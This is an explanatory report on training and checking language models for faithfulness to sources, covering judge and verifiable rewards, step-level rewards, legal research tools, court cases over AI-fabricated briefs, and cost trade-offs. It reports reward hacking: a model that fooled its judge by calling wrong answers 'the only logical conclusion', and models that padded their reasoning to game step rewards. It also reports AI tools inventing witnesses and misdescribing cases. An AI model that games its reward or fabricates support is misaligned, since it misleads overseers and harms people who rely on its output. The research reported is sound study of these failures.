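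Training with a judge can only be as accurate as the judge. The newer judges for FACTS Grounding passed between a third and a half of the answers that people had rated unfaithful. According to Reflection, judges also become less reliable as inputs get longer. The paper therefore adds a second environment in which a program can check the answers.

This environment starts with a database. Suppose one table lists falls on each hospital ward by month and another lists the nurses on each ward. A question might be how many nurses work on the ward that had the most falls in March. The database software finds the March records, ranks the wards by falls, counts the nurses on the top ward, and returns the count along with the records it used. Reflection's system turns those records into documents and adds irrelevant ones as distractions. The model has to find the answer by reading the documents, and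 a simple rule can check the answer however long they are.

The rule avoids the judge's mistakes but checks only the answer. It can confirm that the answer is 14, but not that every sentence of a long explanation has support. The judge checks all the claims, so the two environments complement each other.

After training that included both environments, Beam scored 67.5% on LongBench-v2, compared with 66.3% for Alibaba's much larger Qwen 3.8 Max. This benchmark tests understanding and reasoning over long texts, and a model could answer its questions correctly but still add unsupported details to a summary. Reflection's table of general capabilities has no measure of faithfulness to a source. Beam's training also included many other tasks, so the score does not show how much these environments helped.

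### Rewards from judges that models learn to fool

Rentschler and Roberts showed that training can fail when a judge is the only source of reward. They trained a small model on school mathematics problems. The reward was the probability that a judge would answer "Yes" to "Is the answer correct?" Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but when training continued for much longer, it collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to repeat its answer and call it "the only logical conclusion", which led the judge to accept wrong solutions.

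Averaging the verdicts of four judges did not prevent the collapse, but giving the judge the correct answers to 10% of the problems did. Giving it the answers to only 1% worked nearly as well. The experiment used math problems, but it suggests that including a few tasks with known answers could help keep a faithfulness judge reliable. Beam's database questions might also have this benefit, although Reflection introduced them for a different reason.

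*Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) uses unreliable checkers more cautiously. The model writes two similarly worded summaries of a document, and two automatic metrics score both. The pair becomes training data for DPO only if both metrics score the same summary higher. Because the wording is similar, the model is less likely to learn differences in style instead of accuracy. The pairs are fixed before training, so the model also has less opportunity to find inaccurate outputs that score well. However, an error that both metrics miss can still enter the data.

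### Correct answers from unfaithful reasoning

Rewarding only the final answer can make a model's written reasoning less faithful to the source. If the model invents a fact in its reasoning but still reaches the right answer, GRPO makes the whole output more likely, including the invented fact.

In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) collected reasoning from ten models and had people label each step as faithful or unfaithful to the supplied text. Of the outputs with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the correct answer. They chose cases on which automatic judges disagreed, so the figure may not apply to typical outputs.

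They then trained three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 with GRPO. One version received a reward only for the final answer, while the other also received a reward from a model trained to recognise faithful steps. The table gives the average faithfulness of the reasoning steps, as scored by a Qwen model.

| Parameters | Before training | Reward for the answer only | Reward for the answer and the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
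| 1.7 billion | 67.7 | 63.6 | 74.6 |
| 4 billion | 77.3 | 77.7 | 78.7 |
| 8 billion | 78.3 | 76.1 | 79.1 |

With the answer-only reward, the smallest model answered more questions correctly, but its reasoning became less faithful. Adding the step reward reversed the drop in faithfulness and slightly improved its answers. The effect was much smaller for the 8-billion-parameter model, and the 4-billion-parameter model's faithfulness had not dropped. Results from a second judge, from Google's Gemma family, were similar. However, models from both judges' families had labelled the data used to train the step reward, so the judges may miss the same errors as the reward does and overstate the gain.

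Two more methods, both called FaithRL, also reward individual steps. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses a small checker to read each sentence of the reasoning. When the checker finds an unfaithful sentence, the software cuts the reasoning off just before it and has the model continue from there. GRPO can then compare two outputs that differ only after that point. If the final answer is correct, each faithful sentence also adds a point and each unfaithful one subtracts one.

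In their tests, ordinary GRPO lowered the share of Qwen3 1.7B's final answers that a judge accepted as faithful from 90.1% to 81.8%. With step rewards, the share was 91.5%. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek, ordinary GRPO raised the share from 66.2% to 77.3% but made the model's reasoning less faithful.

Nie and colleagues also tested whether an unfaithful step matters if the answer is right. They had GPT-5.2 write new questions based on the false steps, and the two small models gave unfaithful answers to 59.5% and 48.8% of them. These figures overstate the problem because the researchers kept only the hardest of five questions for each case, but they still show that a misreading that is harmless for one question can cause an error on another.

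Models can exploit step rewards too. Under this method, the model began to pad its reasoning with faithful sentences that added nothing, so Nie and colleagues penalised repeated phrases and sentences that closely resembled earlier ones. Despite the extra checks, training Qwen3 1.7B took 29.3 GPU hours, compared with 35.6 for ordinary GRPO, because the model wrote only about an eighth as much text.

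*FaithRL* (Gui, Li et al., 2026) checks whether each reasoning step uses the evidence needed for the question. The method reinforces only the faithful steps when an output has a positive advantage, and penalises only the unfaithful steps when the advantage is negative. A model that reasons correctly until its last step is therefore not penalised for the earlier ones. The share of faithful steps rose from 51.4% to 82.5% during training, while ordinary GRPO produced no meaningful improvement.

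Their reward also encourages abstention. Let *x* be the share of questions the model answered correctly before training, and *y* the share it answered wrongly. A correct answer earns *y* points, a wrong one loses *x*, and abstaining on an answerable question scores zero. Answering is worthwhile only if the model's chance of being right is above *x*/(*x* + *y*). On one test, Llama 3.1 8B started with 54.1% correct and 32.8% wrong, so its threshold would be 62%. Qwen2.5 7B started with 59.2% correct and 16.3% wrong, so its threshold would be 78%. A model that rarely made mistakes before training must therefore be more confident before it answers.

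Across three tests that included unanswerable questions, Llama gave wrong answers 9.8% of the time after this training, compared with 16.1% after ordinary GRPO. The method increased computation by less than 15%. But it needs training questions with the relevant evidence already marked, which a hospital or law firm would probably have to pay experts to produce.

### Repeating false documents

A model rewarded for naming Dunedin as the capital in counterfactual training may also repeat a false claim from a web page. On FaithEval, a test with false documents, CANOE raised the share of answers that followed the document from 52.0% to 74.6%. This is the right behaviour if the user wants to know what the document says, but if the user wants the truth and the search system has retrieved a bad page, the model will repeat the falsehood more often.

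CANOE training did not appear to erase what the model knew. When Si and colleagues asked the FaithEval questions without any document, the model did about as well as before. Its accuracy with retrieved passages rose from 44.8% to 51.7%. Those passages were probably more often irrelevant than false, so this is weak evidence about how the model handles misleading ones.

CANOE's rewards may also discourage the model from warning the user that the passage is wrong. A short answer such as "Dunedin, according to the passage, but the capital is really Wellington" would fail the exact match. The same warning in the long answer could lead the model to answer "Wellington" in the proxy test and lose that point too.

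A model can learn to follow its sources more closely without training on counterfactual examples. Rentschler and Roberts trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on ordinary reading-comprehension questions, and its score for following false documents on FaithEval rose from 28.2% to 61.8%. Adding a reward for answers that the passage supported, whether or not they seemed true, raised the score to 70.4%. The first increase partly reflects that the model got better at answering questions in general, since its accuracy on the ordinary questions rose from 32.8% to 62.1%.

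Some researchers want this deference. Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Faithfulness-QA*, built 99,094 examples by replacing names in passages, to train models to prefer the document to their own knowledge. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) uses counterfactual examples for the same purpose. But *Task Matters* (2025) warns that blindly following a document can be particularly harmful when a model is evaluating other text, and recommends adjusting the balance between the document and the model's own knowledge to suit the task.

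*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) also uses reinforcement learning. It rewards the model for answering correctly from memory when there is no document, for using a document that helps, and for relying on its own correct knowledge when a document is misleading. This suits a search assistant, but it could be dangerous for summarising a contract or patient record, where the model may treat an unusual term or dose as an error when the summary should report what the document says.

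*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) argues against any fixed rule that favours either the document or the model's memory. It cites two answers that were faithful to their sources, but the sources were a joke in a forum thread and a satirical article. It proposes first estimating how reliable the documents are, then weighing them against the model's own knowledge. A developer could set that estimate high for signed contracts and lower for web pages.

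A simpler precaution is to attribute the claim to the passage. "According to the passage, Dunedin is the capital of New Zealand" is faithful to the passage and true even though the passage is wrong. CANOE gives this wording the same three points as stating the falsehood as fact, so its rewards do not encourage attribution.

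## High-stakes use: legal research tools and court filings

Lawyers in the United States support their arguments by citing earlier court decisions. A citation can be wrong because the case does not exist or because the lawyer misdescribes a real case. Software can rule out invented cases by linking every citation to a database of real ones, but these links do not prevent misdescriptions, which are failures of faithfulness.

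In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three commercial research tools for both kinds of error. Lexis+ AI (LexisNexis) and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research (Thomson Reuters) retrieve cases, statutes and regulations and write an answer from them. Ask Practical Law AI (also Thomson Reuters) draws only on guidance written by the company's own lawyers. For comparison, the researchers asked GPT-4 the same questions without giving it any documents.

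### How the researchers graded the answers

Each tool answered 202 questions. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exam preparation, and 70 concerned recent changes in the law or differences between courts. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers registered the questions publicly before the test, so they could not choose ones they knew the tools would get wrong.

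Lawyers' questions rarely have one-word answers, so the team graded every reply by hand. The table adapts their example question, whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage.

| Reply | Grade |
|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right | Accurate |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, which concerns police questioning | Hallucinated, because the source does not support the claim |
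| Yes, with no citation | Incomplete |
| No | Hallucinated, because the answer is false |
| A refusal to answer | Incomplete |

To count as accurate, a reply had to be correct and "grounded" in a valid source. This standard is stricter than faithfulness, because a reply that matches the retrieved document still fails if that document is not the governing law. However, a reply that answered only part of the question could still count as correct. Another grader independently marked 48 of the replies, and the two sets of grades matched on 85.4% of them.

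### Error rates in 2024

The last two columns help to explain the differences between the tools. The share of complete replies is calculated from the other percentages.

| Tool | Accurate (%) | Incomplete (%) | Hallucinated (%) | Hallucinated share of complete replies (%) | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65 | 18 | 17 | 21 | 219 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42 | 25 | 33 | 44 | 350 |
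| Ask Practical Law AI | 20 | 62 | 17 | 46 | 175 |

Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated no more often than Lexis+ AI overall, but only because it often failed to give a usable answer. Nearly half of its complete answers were wrong.

Westlaw's tool wrote the longest replies, which gave it more chances to make a mistake. If Lexis+ AI's replies had been as long and errors were independent, about 26% of them would have contained an error. Length may account for roughly half of the gap between Lexis+ AI's 17% error rate and Westlaw's 33%.

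The false-premise questions did not inflate the error rates, since the tools were most accurate on those and less accurate on questions that resemble lawyers' ordinary work. GPT-4 hallucinated more often than the commercial tools, but that comparison is harder to interpret because it was prompted not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which may have led it to guess.

These rates are for products from the spring of 2024. Westlaw's tool appears to have run on GPT-4, and LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon after the test. A law firm choosing a tool in late 2026 cannot assume that current versions still make as many errors or that they now make few.

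### Real cases, false descriptions

Many of the errors were false accounts of real decisions. Westlaw's tool reported that in *Robers v. United States*, the Supreme Court had decided that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has recovered part of the money. The court decided the opposite. The tool also said that a court had recognised the intellectual property rights of players in the online game *Second Life*, but the court was only describing an announcement by the defendant, the company that ran the game.

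Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law that made unauthorised camping on state land a crime, and cited *Byrd v. State*. The decision describes that law, but the court struck it down. A checker given only the passage describing the law could mark the claim as supported.

Westlaw's tool also sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software added citations after writing the reply and left out any that the company's database marked as bad law. If so, omitting those citations left readers with no source to check for the claims most likely to be false.

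The vendors had promised more than this. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". The disagreement is partly about what "hallucination" means. The LexisNexis claim is true if it means only that each link leads to a real document, and one Thomson Reuters executive appeared to use the word only for invented cases, statutes and regulations. With the second version of its tool, LexisNexis said it was not promising perfection, but it repeated the claim about linked citations. Thomson Reuters refused the researchers access to Westlaw's tool three times and granted it only after they published their first results.

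### Invented witnesses in New Mexico

Stephen Aarons, a lawyer in Santa Fe, was handling the appeal of a man serving a life sentence for murder. *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal* (Scarcella, 2026) reports that he gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other case materials and expected "a bulletproof summary" of the trial.

The lawyer's brief contained testimony from four witnesses who did not exist, two of them police officers. According to Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026), which summarises the court's order, the brief also attributed false testimony to three real people and misrepresented two real state supreme court decisions. Some of the false testimony concerned the gunman's clothing and threats by the defendant, which could matter a great deal in a murder case.

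Olaque (2026) reports in *New Mexico Supreme Court finds attorney in contempt of court* that Aarons told the justices he had not checked the summary against the transcript. Searching the transcript for each witness's name would probably have exposed the four invented witnesses within minutes, although a computer-generated transcript may misspell some names. The same search would have found the three real people, so catching the false testimony attributed to them required reading what they said.

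In September 2026, the court held Aarons in contempt, fined him $5,000 and referred him to the state's disciplinary board. It also struck every brief in the appeal and appointed a public defender, so the client had to start again.

### Missing quotation marks in Delaware

In January 2026, the defendants' lawyers in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees, told Delaware's Court of Chancery that the plaintiffs' brief contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and false statements of law. The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyer, Richard Rollo, filed a corrected version and acknowledged that he had used a generative AI tool to revise the brief. The corrected version still contained many of the errors.

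In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026) found that the correction had removed the quotation marks but kept the false accounts of the cases. For example, it still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the idea that people who manage an organisation on others' behalf almost always have a financial stake in its success. *Perconti* does not contain that idea and concerns the use of company money for personal benefit. Rollo nevertheless wrote to the court that the cases were real and supported his arguments.

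Removing the quotation marks made the remaining errors harder to find, because a text search can show that a quoted sentence is missing from a decision, but a paraphrase has no exact words to search for. The table shows which checks would catch the errors in the two filings and in the Stanford test.

| Error | Check that catches it | Check that can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | Look up the citation in a legal database | Read the brief for plausibility |
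| Invented quotation from a real case | Search the decision for the exact words | Look up the citation |
| False account of a real case | Read the decision | Search for quotations |
| Accurate account of an overruled case | Look up how later courts treated the case | Read only the decision itself |
| Invented witness | Search the transcript for the name | Check the brief's legal citations |
| False testimony from a real witness | Read that person's testimony | Search the transcript for the name |

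The quick checks test whether the cited material exists, while the slower ones compare its meaning with the claim, as automatic checkers such as MiniCheck also do. A checker given *Perconti* and the sentence from the brief might well have flagged the sentence, but checkers still miss too many unsupported claims to replace reading the source.

### What the person who signs must do

Under Rule 11 of the Court of Chancery, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that, to the best of the lawyer's knowledge and after a reasonable inquiry, existing law supports its legal arguments. Vice Chancellor Will wrote that lawyers cannot meet this duty "by relying on a paralegal, much less on an artificial intelligence program". She did not object to lawyers using AI, provided they carefully verify the output.

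She had dealt with the same problem a year earlier in *Daniel Jaiyong An v. Archblock, Inc* (Will, 2025). She noted in a letter to the parties that some authorities in the petitioner's motion did not support the points he cited them for. She then ordered him to attach a sworn statement to any later filing he prepared with AI. The statement had to name the tool, identify the passages it had produced and confirm that a human had reviewed them. The review had to establish that each authority "stands for the cited proposition", which requires more than looking up the citation.

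Professional bodies take a similar position. *Ethical Pitfalls in the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, an ethics column from the American Inns of Court, an association of lawyers and judges, warns that lawyers cannot delegate this responsibility to software. It describes a case in which the judge ordered the defendants and their lawyers to pay for the delay caused by false quotations. The bar associations of California, New York and Florida have also published guidance, and by May 2024 more than 25 federal judges had told lawyers to disclose or limit their use of AI.

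Receiving a draft late does not remove the duty either. In a federal case in Delaware, a magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules by filing a brief with AI-generated authorities. One of them had received the brief at the last minute, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. He accepted responsibility and was not fined.

A similar duty may soon apply to judges. A bill introduced in New York in November 2026 would make it misconduct for a judge to knowingly or recklessly use fabricated legal authority in a ruling. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the bill covers invented decisions and materially false descriptions of real ones.

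The person who signs a court filing is responsible for every claim in it, so any system that produces filings includes a human check. The error rate that matters is the one that remains after that check. Suppose a brief has 30 citations, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong. About 26% of such briefs would contain an error. A reviewer who catches 90% of the errors would reduce that to about 3%, while one who catches half would reduce it only to 14%. To estimate its own rate, a firm has to know how many errors its reviewers catch as well as how accurate its software is.

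### How well people check

Reviewers may catch fewer than nine errors in ten. At a 1% error rate, about one citation in 100 is bad, and each good one gives a reviewer a little more reason to trust the next. Checking is also slow, because the linked decision may run to dozens of pages. A busy reviewer may check only that the link works, and the citation can then make a false claim more convincing than it would have been without one.

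Physicians in Verma and colleagues' study often relied on the AI summary alone, but the researchers did not plant errors in the summaries, so the study cannot show how many errors the physicians would have missed. Evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment missed most of the wrong answers after the model's training, but they were rushed, and the model they judged was wrong about half the time. Neither study measures how well an expert with enough time checks output that is nearly always right.

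Training lawyers in the risks of AI does not guarantee that they will check its output. Brinsa reports that Rollo chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of Perplexity Enterprise, the AI search tool he used on the brief. He left the citations to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, then filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself. The firm's policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed its course on AI ethics. In November 2026, Vice Chancellor Will ordered Rollo to pay $2,500 but excused the firm because of these precautions. One case cannot show how often such policies fail. In this one, three people could have read *Perconti* before the brief reached the court, and the false account of it remained even after the other side complained.

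Careful checking also reduces the time that AI saves. Magesh and colleagues cite a review of AI products by law firms, which found that having to verify the output made any efficiency gain hard to measure. If a lawyer has to read every cited case in full, a tool that writes the first draft may save less time than one that only finds the cases.

### Requirements for high-stakes use

Before using a system for high-stakes work, an organisation should test it on the intended task with its own documents and measure the share of outputs that contain a serious error. A system's score on legal research is weak evidence of how well it summarises trial transcripts. If a share *p* of outputs contains a serious error, the chance of finding none in *n* outputs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A team that checks 50 outputs and finds no serious error can therefore be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 6%.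 To be equally confident that it is below 1%, the team needs 299 outputs without a serious error. It should test drafts both before and after human review to measure how much the review reduces the error rate.

Evaluations also need to grade errors by harm, as Asgari and colleagues did in their study of clinical notes. Magesh and colleagues gave the same grade to a reply that named the wrong author of an opinion and one that reversed what the Supreme Court had decided. That is reasonable for comparing products, but the wrong name might only embarrass a lawyer, while the reversed decision could lose the case. A firm might accept a few minor errors per hundred briefs but no invented testimony.

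Each claim needs a citation the reviewer can look up quickly, such as a transcript page and line or a paragraph of the decision. The reviewer should be able to see the surrounding text, because the *Byrd* error is obvious only to someone who reads on to the court's ruling. For a legal authority, the system should also show whether later courts have overruled it. The system should flag any claim without a source in the draft, so that the reviewer either finds support for it or deletes it.

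Finally, a named person has to check the filing, with enough time and expertise, and the authority to stop it. In *Leiske*, Vice Chancellor Will ordered Rollo to explain who had entered the prompts, how the output got into the brief, what instructions the paralegal had received and whether any lawyer had verified the cited text. A firm that records these details as it works can find out which step failed. It can also test its reviewers by planting a few known errors in practice drafts and counting how many they catch.

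## Comparing the four routes and choosing among them

The table compares the routes on cost, labelled data, measured faithfulness and suitability for high-stakes use. It splits fine-tuning into rows for imitating examples and DPO, and reinforcement learning into rows for human feedback and automatic rewards.

| Route | Cost | Labelled data | Measured faithfulness | High-stakes use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
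| Prompting | No training run | About £250 for doctors to check 25 clinical notes | Major omissions in 25 clinical notes fell from 24 to 10 | The same instruction can help one model and harm another |
| Checking | $0.24 for MiniCheck to check 13,000 claims | None for a ready-made checker; at least 99 labelled answers for a 99% guarantee | Errors in hospital summaries fell from 29 to between 22 and 25 | Points a reviewer to doubtful claims but misses omissions |
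| Supervised fine-tuning | 8 hours on two graphics processors for a 70-billion-parameter model | 72 hours to mark errors in 100 examples | Errors in hospital summaries rose from 29 to 57 with doctors' summaries as targets | The model learns whatever errors its examples contain |
| DPO | One training run, then no extra model calls per output | None if a detector produces the pairs | Errors in hospital summaries fell from 29 to 15 | Contradicted claims stayed at 8 |
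| RLHF | Roughly 460 hours of rating for GopherCite | 27,425 human comparisons | Good answers to factual questions rose from 50.4% to 60.9% | Raters may reward answers that only look supported |
| Automatic rewards | From 29 GPU hours for a small model to four weeks on 10,500 GPUs for Beam | None for CANOE's 10,000 synthetic questions | CANOE's average score rose from 57.4 to 73.6 | CANOE repeated false documents more often and had no practice in abstaining |

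### Rates from different studies

The figures in a column come from different tasks, models and judges, so they can't be used to rank the routes. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (Khoruzhaya, Varyukhina and colleagues, 2026), a checklist for reporting research on medical summaries, cites a review of 30 studies in which hallucination rates ran from 1.47% to 61.6%. The lowest rate matches the per-sentence rate that Asgari and colleagues found. Their notes averaged 29 sentences, so if errors were independent, about 35% of the notes would contain at least one. The same notes could therefore appear near the bottom of the range or more than halfway up it, depending on whether the rate is per sentence or per note.

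Comparisons within one study are safer because the documents, judges and counting rules stay the same. Two studies compare several routes this way. Seethakantha and colleagues found the fewest errors after DPO, followed by revision with a detector, prompting and supervised fine-tuning, in that order. Si and colleagues found that training with CANOE's automatic rewards had the highest average score, followed by two kinds of preference training. Supervised fine-tuning scored slightly below no training.

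Both studies found that imitating examples can fail to help a model, while training on better and worse outputs can work on the same model. They do not rank all the routes, because neither includes RLHF and only the hospital study includes checking. Other studies have similar gaps. For example, *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* does not compare its methods with DPO.

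### When training costs less than checking

The cost of any route has a fixed part *F*, for labels, training and testing, and a cost *c* for each output. For *N* outputs:

total cost = *F* + *cN*

Training becomes cheaper than checking once the number of outputs, *N*, exceeds the extra fixed cost of training divided by the saving per output. This comparison only makes sense if both routes reach an acceptable error rate.

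In late 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's *Flagship models* listed the same prices for their small models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna: $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. The mid-range models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, both cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* put the median rent for an H100, a graphics processor suited to training, at $3.92 an hour.

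The calculation below uses Anthropic's prices and these assumptions:

- A source has 10,000 tokens. The output has 500 tokens and makes 20 claims.
- The checker reads the whole source for every claim and writes 200 tokens about each, including its reasoning.
- The provider stores the source after the first check. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to store text for five minutes, then a tenth of the price for each rereading by Haiku 5.5 or a twentieth for Sonnet 5.5.
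- Training needs 100 examples that take clinicians 72 hours to mark, as in the study by Hegselmann and colleagues, and ten training runs of 16 GPU hours each.
- Training takes 80 more hours of an engineer's time than setting up a checker.
- Clinicians and engineers both cost $100 an hour. This is a round figure, and local pay could easily be half or double that.
- The trained model costs as much per output as the untrained one, and both routes need the same final test.

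Training then costs an extra $7,200 for labels, $627 for computing and $8,000 for engineering, or about $15,800 in total. Computing is only 4% of this, so cheaper processors would hardly change the result.

Checking one output with Haiku 5.5 costs about half a cent: $0.00125 to store the source, $0.0019 to reread it 19 times and $0.002 to generate the checker's text. The table gives the break-even point for saving this cost and for three other kinds of saving.

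| What training saves on each output | Saving | Outputs needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Checks by Haiku 5.5 | $0.005 | 3.1 million |
| Checks by Sonnet 5.5 | $0.084 | 188,000 |
| A clinician's review of every flagged claim | $10.08 | 1,600 |
| A clinician's review of the flags that disappear if training halves the errors | $0.88 | 18,000 |

The two rows on clinicians use the earlier hypothetical checker, which flagged 121 of 1,000 claims, or 2.4 per output. At two and a half minutes per flagged claim, a clinician would spend six minutes reviewing each output. Training would save all of that time only if it made review unnecessary, and none of the studies shows that it does.

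Suppose instead that training halves the number of unsupported claims from 30 to 15 per 1,000. The checker would still flag about 111 claims, because most of its flags were false alarms before training. The clinician would save only half a minute per output. The checker would also miss half as many errors, 3 instead of 6, which is probably a better reason for a hospital to train the model than the saving in labour.

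### Hosting, changing prices and reasoning

The assumption that a trained model costs no more to run is not always true. OpenAI has closed fine-tuning to new users, although existing customers can keep training GPT-4.1 models for the coming months. An organisation starting now may therefore have to train an open-weight model and run it itself. Renting one L40S, a cheaper processor than the H100, costs about $14,000 a year at Sarı's median of $1.60 an hour. The same amount would cover writing and checking about 2.2 million outputs with Haiku 5.5. If users can wait until morning, renting the processor for only a few hours each night would cost less.

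Prices also change faster than most organisations revise their plans. According to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026), OpenAI cut the price of its small GPT-5.6 Luna by about 80% in July, to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. Before the cut, the same checks would have cost about 5.5 cents per output with the same storage discounts, and training would have broken even at about 285,000 outputs, compared with 3.1 million after it. A team that trained a model in June to save on checking could have found by November that it would never recover the training cost.

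Prices can also rise. Willison (2026), a programmer who tracks model prices, reported that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon were due to double in price on 1 December. He also warned that the price per token is a poor guide to the total cost, because models write very different amounts of reasoning. He cites tests by Artificial Analysis in which Haiku 5.5, at the same price per token, cost about $0.04 per task at low reasoning effort and $0.25 at very high effort. A team should measure the cost of a few hundred real outputs before relying on a calculation like the one above. Both companies halve their prices for delayed processing, which is useful when nobody needs the results at once.

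Reinforcement learning has the widest range of computing costs. Nie and colleagues needed 29 GPU hours for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, which would cost about $115 at the H100 price. Reflection trained Beam for four weeks on about 10,500 Nvidia GB300 processors. If all of them ran throughout, that is about 7.1 million GPU hours, or about $35 million at the median price for reserved B300s, which are closely related chips. Beam's training covered programming and many other skills, so faithfulness accounts for only part of this cost.

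### An order for the decisions

For most organisations, a sensible order is to measure errors on their own documents, then try a different model, revise the prompt, add a checker, and train a model only if the earlier steps fall short. Each step generally costs more than the one before, and its results show whether the next is necessary.

Measurement comes first because results from elsewhere transfer poorly. MiniCheck's accuracy, for example, ranged from 59.0% to 86.2% across ten collections. Khoruzhaya and colleagues cite a review of 30 studies, of which only two tested their system on data from another institution and only one analysed the risk to patients. In their checklist, they ask for at least two independent experts for each review, and for evidence that any model used as a judge agrees with people.

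In Williams's study of clinical trial summaries, a small checker running on the researcher's own computer scored every combination of three models and three prompts. Other teams could copy this design, using the scores to choose the most promising combinations and then having people label only those outputs. Baseten, a company that hosts and trains models, looked for types of failure before training an assistant for an insurer. It ran 10,000 customer-style questions through eight models and deliberately included a weak one. Weak models make more mistakes, so they can reveal types of error that would take much longer to find in a strong model's answers.

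To compare two systems, people should label both systems' outputs for the same documents and count the cases in which only one made a serious error. Suppose only system A fails on 12 documents and only system B fails on 4. If the systems were equally reliable, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time. With twice as many documents, a split at least as uneven as 24 to 8 would occur only about 0.7% of the time. Documents on which both systems succeed or both fail do not affect this calculation.

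Trying a different model comes next because it takes little work and can make a large difference. In the hospital study, Gemma 3 4B made 15 errors without training, compared with 29 for Llama 3.1 8B. A larger model is not always better. In tests by Si and colleagues, 72.0% of Llama 3 70B's news summaries had no unsupported statement, compared with 64.2% for Llama 3 8B. But the figure for Qwen2.5 32B was 20.2%, compared with 63.4% for Qwen2.5 7B.

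A better model may also be affordable even if its price looks high. With the same 10,000-token source and 500-token output, a summary costs about $0.001 with Haiku 5.5, $0.025 with Sonnet 5.5 and $0.10 with Claude Fable 5.2, not counting any reasoning tokens. Ten cents buys less than four seconds of a clinician's time at $100 an hour. For a million summaries, however, the most expensive model costs almost $99,000 more than the cheapest.

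A team should usually choose a model before revising the prompt, because an instruction that works on one model can backfire on another, as the request for accuracy did on DeepSeek. Asgari and colleagues had more success with concrete rules, such as listing each medicine with its dose. The team should revise the prompt first if the initial outputs show an obvious gap in the instructions, for example if every model leaves out the follow-up appointment because nobody asked for it.

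A checker is worth adding if the remaining errors are common or serious enough to justify the false alarms. In the hospital study, revision seemed to reduce errors only when a detector guided it, though the difference could be due to chance. A team should skip the checker if omissions are the main problem, but build one in from the start if a single error could do serious harm.

Training comes last because it costs the most to set up and ties the organisation to one model. When a better base model appears, the organisation has to choose between the old trained model and a new round of training and testing. OpenAI will keep customers' fine-tuned models available only until it retires the models underneath. Three circumstances can still justify training:

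- The volume is high enough to pass the break-even point.
- Documents cannot leave the organisation's computers, and the models that fit on those computers make too many errors.
- Users cannot wait for repeated checks and revisions. Seethakantha and colleagues name this delay as a limit of their revision method, whereas their DPO model writes its summary in one pass.

Training may also be worth trying when a particular failure persists after the other steps. Scale AI, which sells services of this kind, reports in *Scaling Enterprise Agent Performance with Reinforcement Learning via Verifiable Feedback Loops* that reinforcement learning with automatic rewards lowered the hallucination rate on unanswerable legal questions to 21%. The trained model still invented answers to about one in five of these questions, so a law firm would need further safeguards.

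Estimates of the data needed for fine-tuning differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Baseten says that successful fine-tuning takes tens of thousands of high-quality examples, while Hegselmann and colleagues reduced errors with 100 cleaned ones. Different goals may explain much of this gap. Baseten's customers include companies whose tools write notes in each doctor's style, whereas Hegselmann and colleagues mainly had to discourage one unwanted behavior. A team can start with 100 examples and measure the effect before paying for more.

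### Internal meeting summaries

Suppose a company summarises 500 one-hour meetings a week. Baseten puts a conversation of a couple of hours at over 30,000 tokens, so each meeting would be about 15,000 tokens. If each summary is 600 tokens, a year of summaries would cost about $47 with Haiku 5.5 or $940 with Sonnet 5.5, not counting reasoning. The company should therefore test both and use the better one. Training would cost many times more than either, even if it eliminated every error.

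The company should prompt the model to list decisions, tasks, deadlines and the people responsible, and to write "not decided" when a discussion ended without agreement. It can then send the summary to everyone who attended. They remember the meeting and can correct mistakes with little effort, so they are better reviewers than an outsider with a transcript.

A simple program could also check that every name and date in the summary appears in the transcript. *Reducing Hallucinations in Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Entity Hallucination Index* (2025) uses a similar comparison, the Entity Hallucination Index, as a training reward. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models Using Entity Hallucination Index for Text Summarization* (2026) reports that training with it made the names and other entities in meeting summaries more accurate. But if Maria agreed to send Tom a contract and the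 summary gives the task to Tom, the comparison misses the error because both names appear in the transcript. For this company, it is more useful as a free check than as a reason to train a model.

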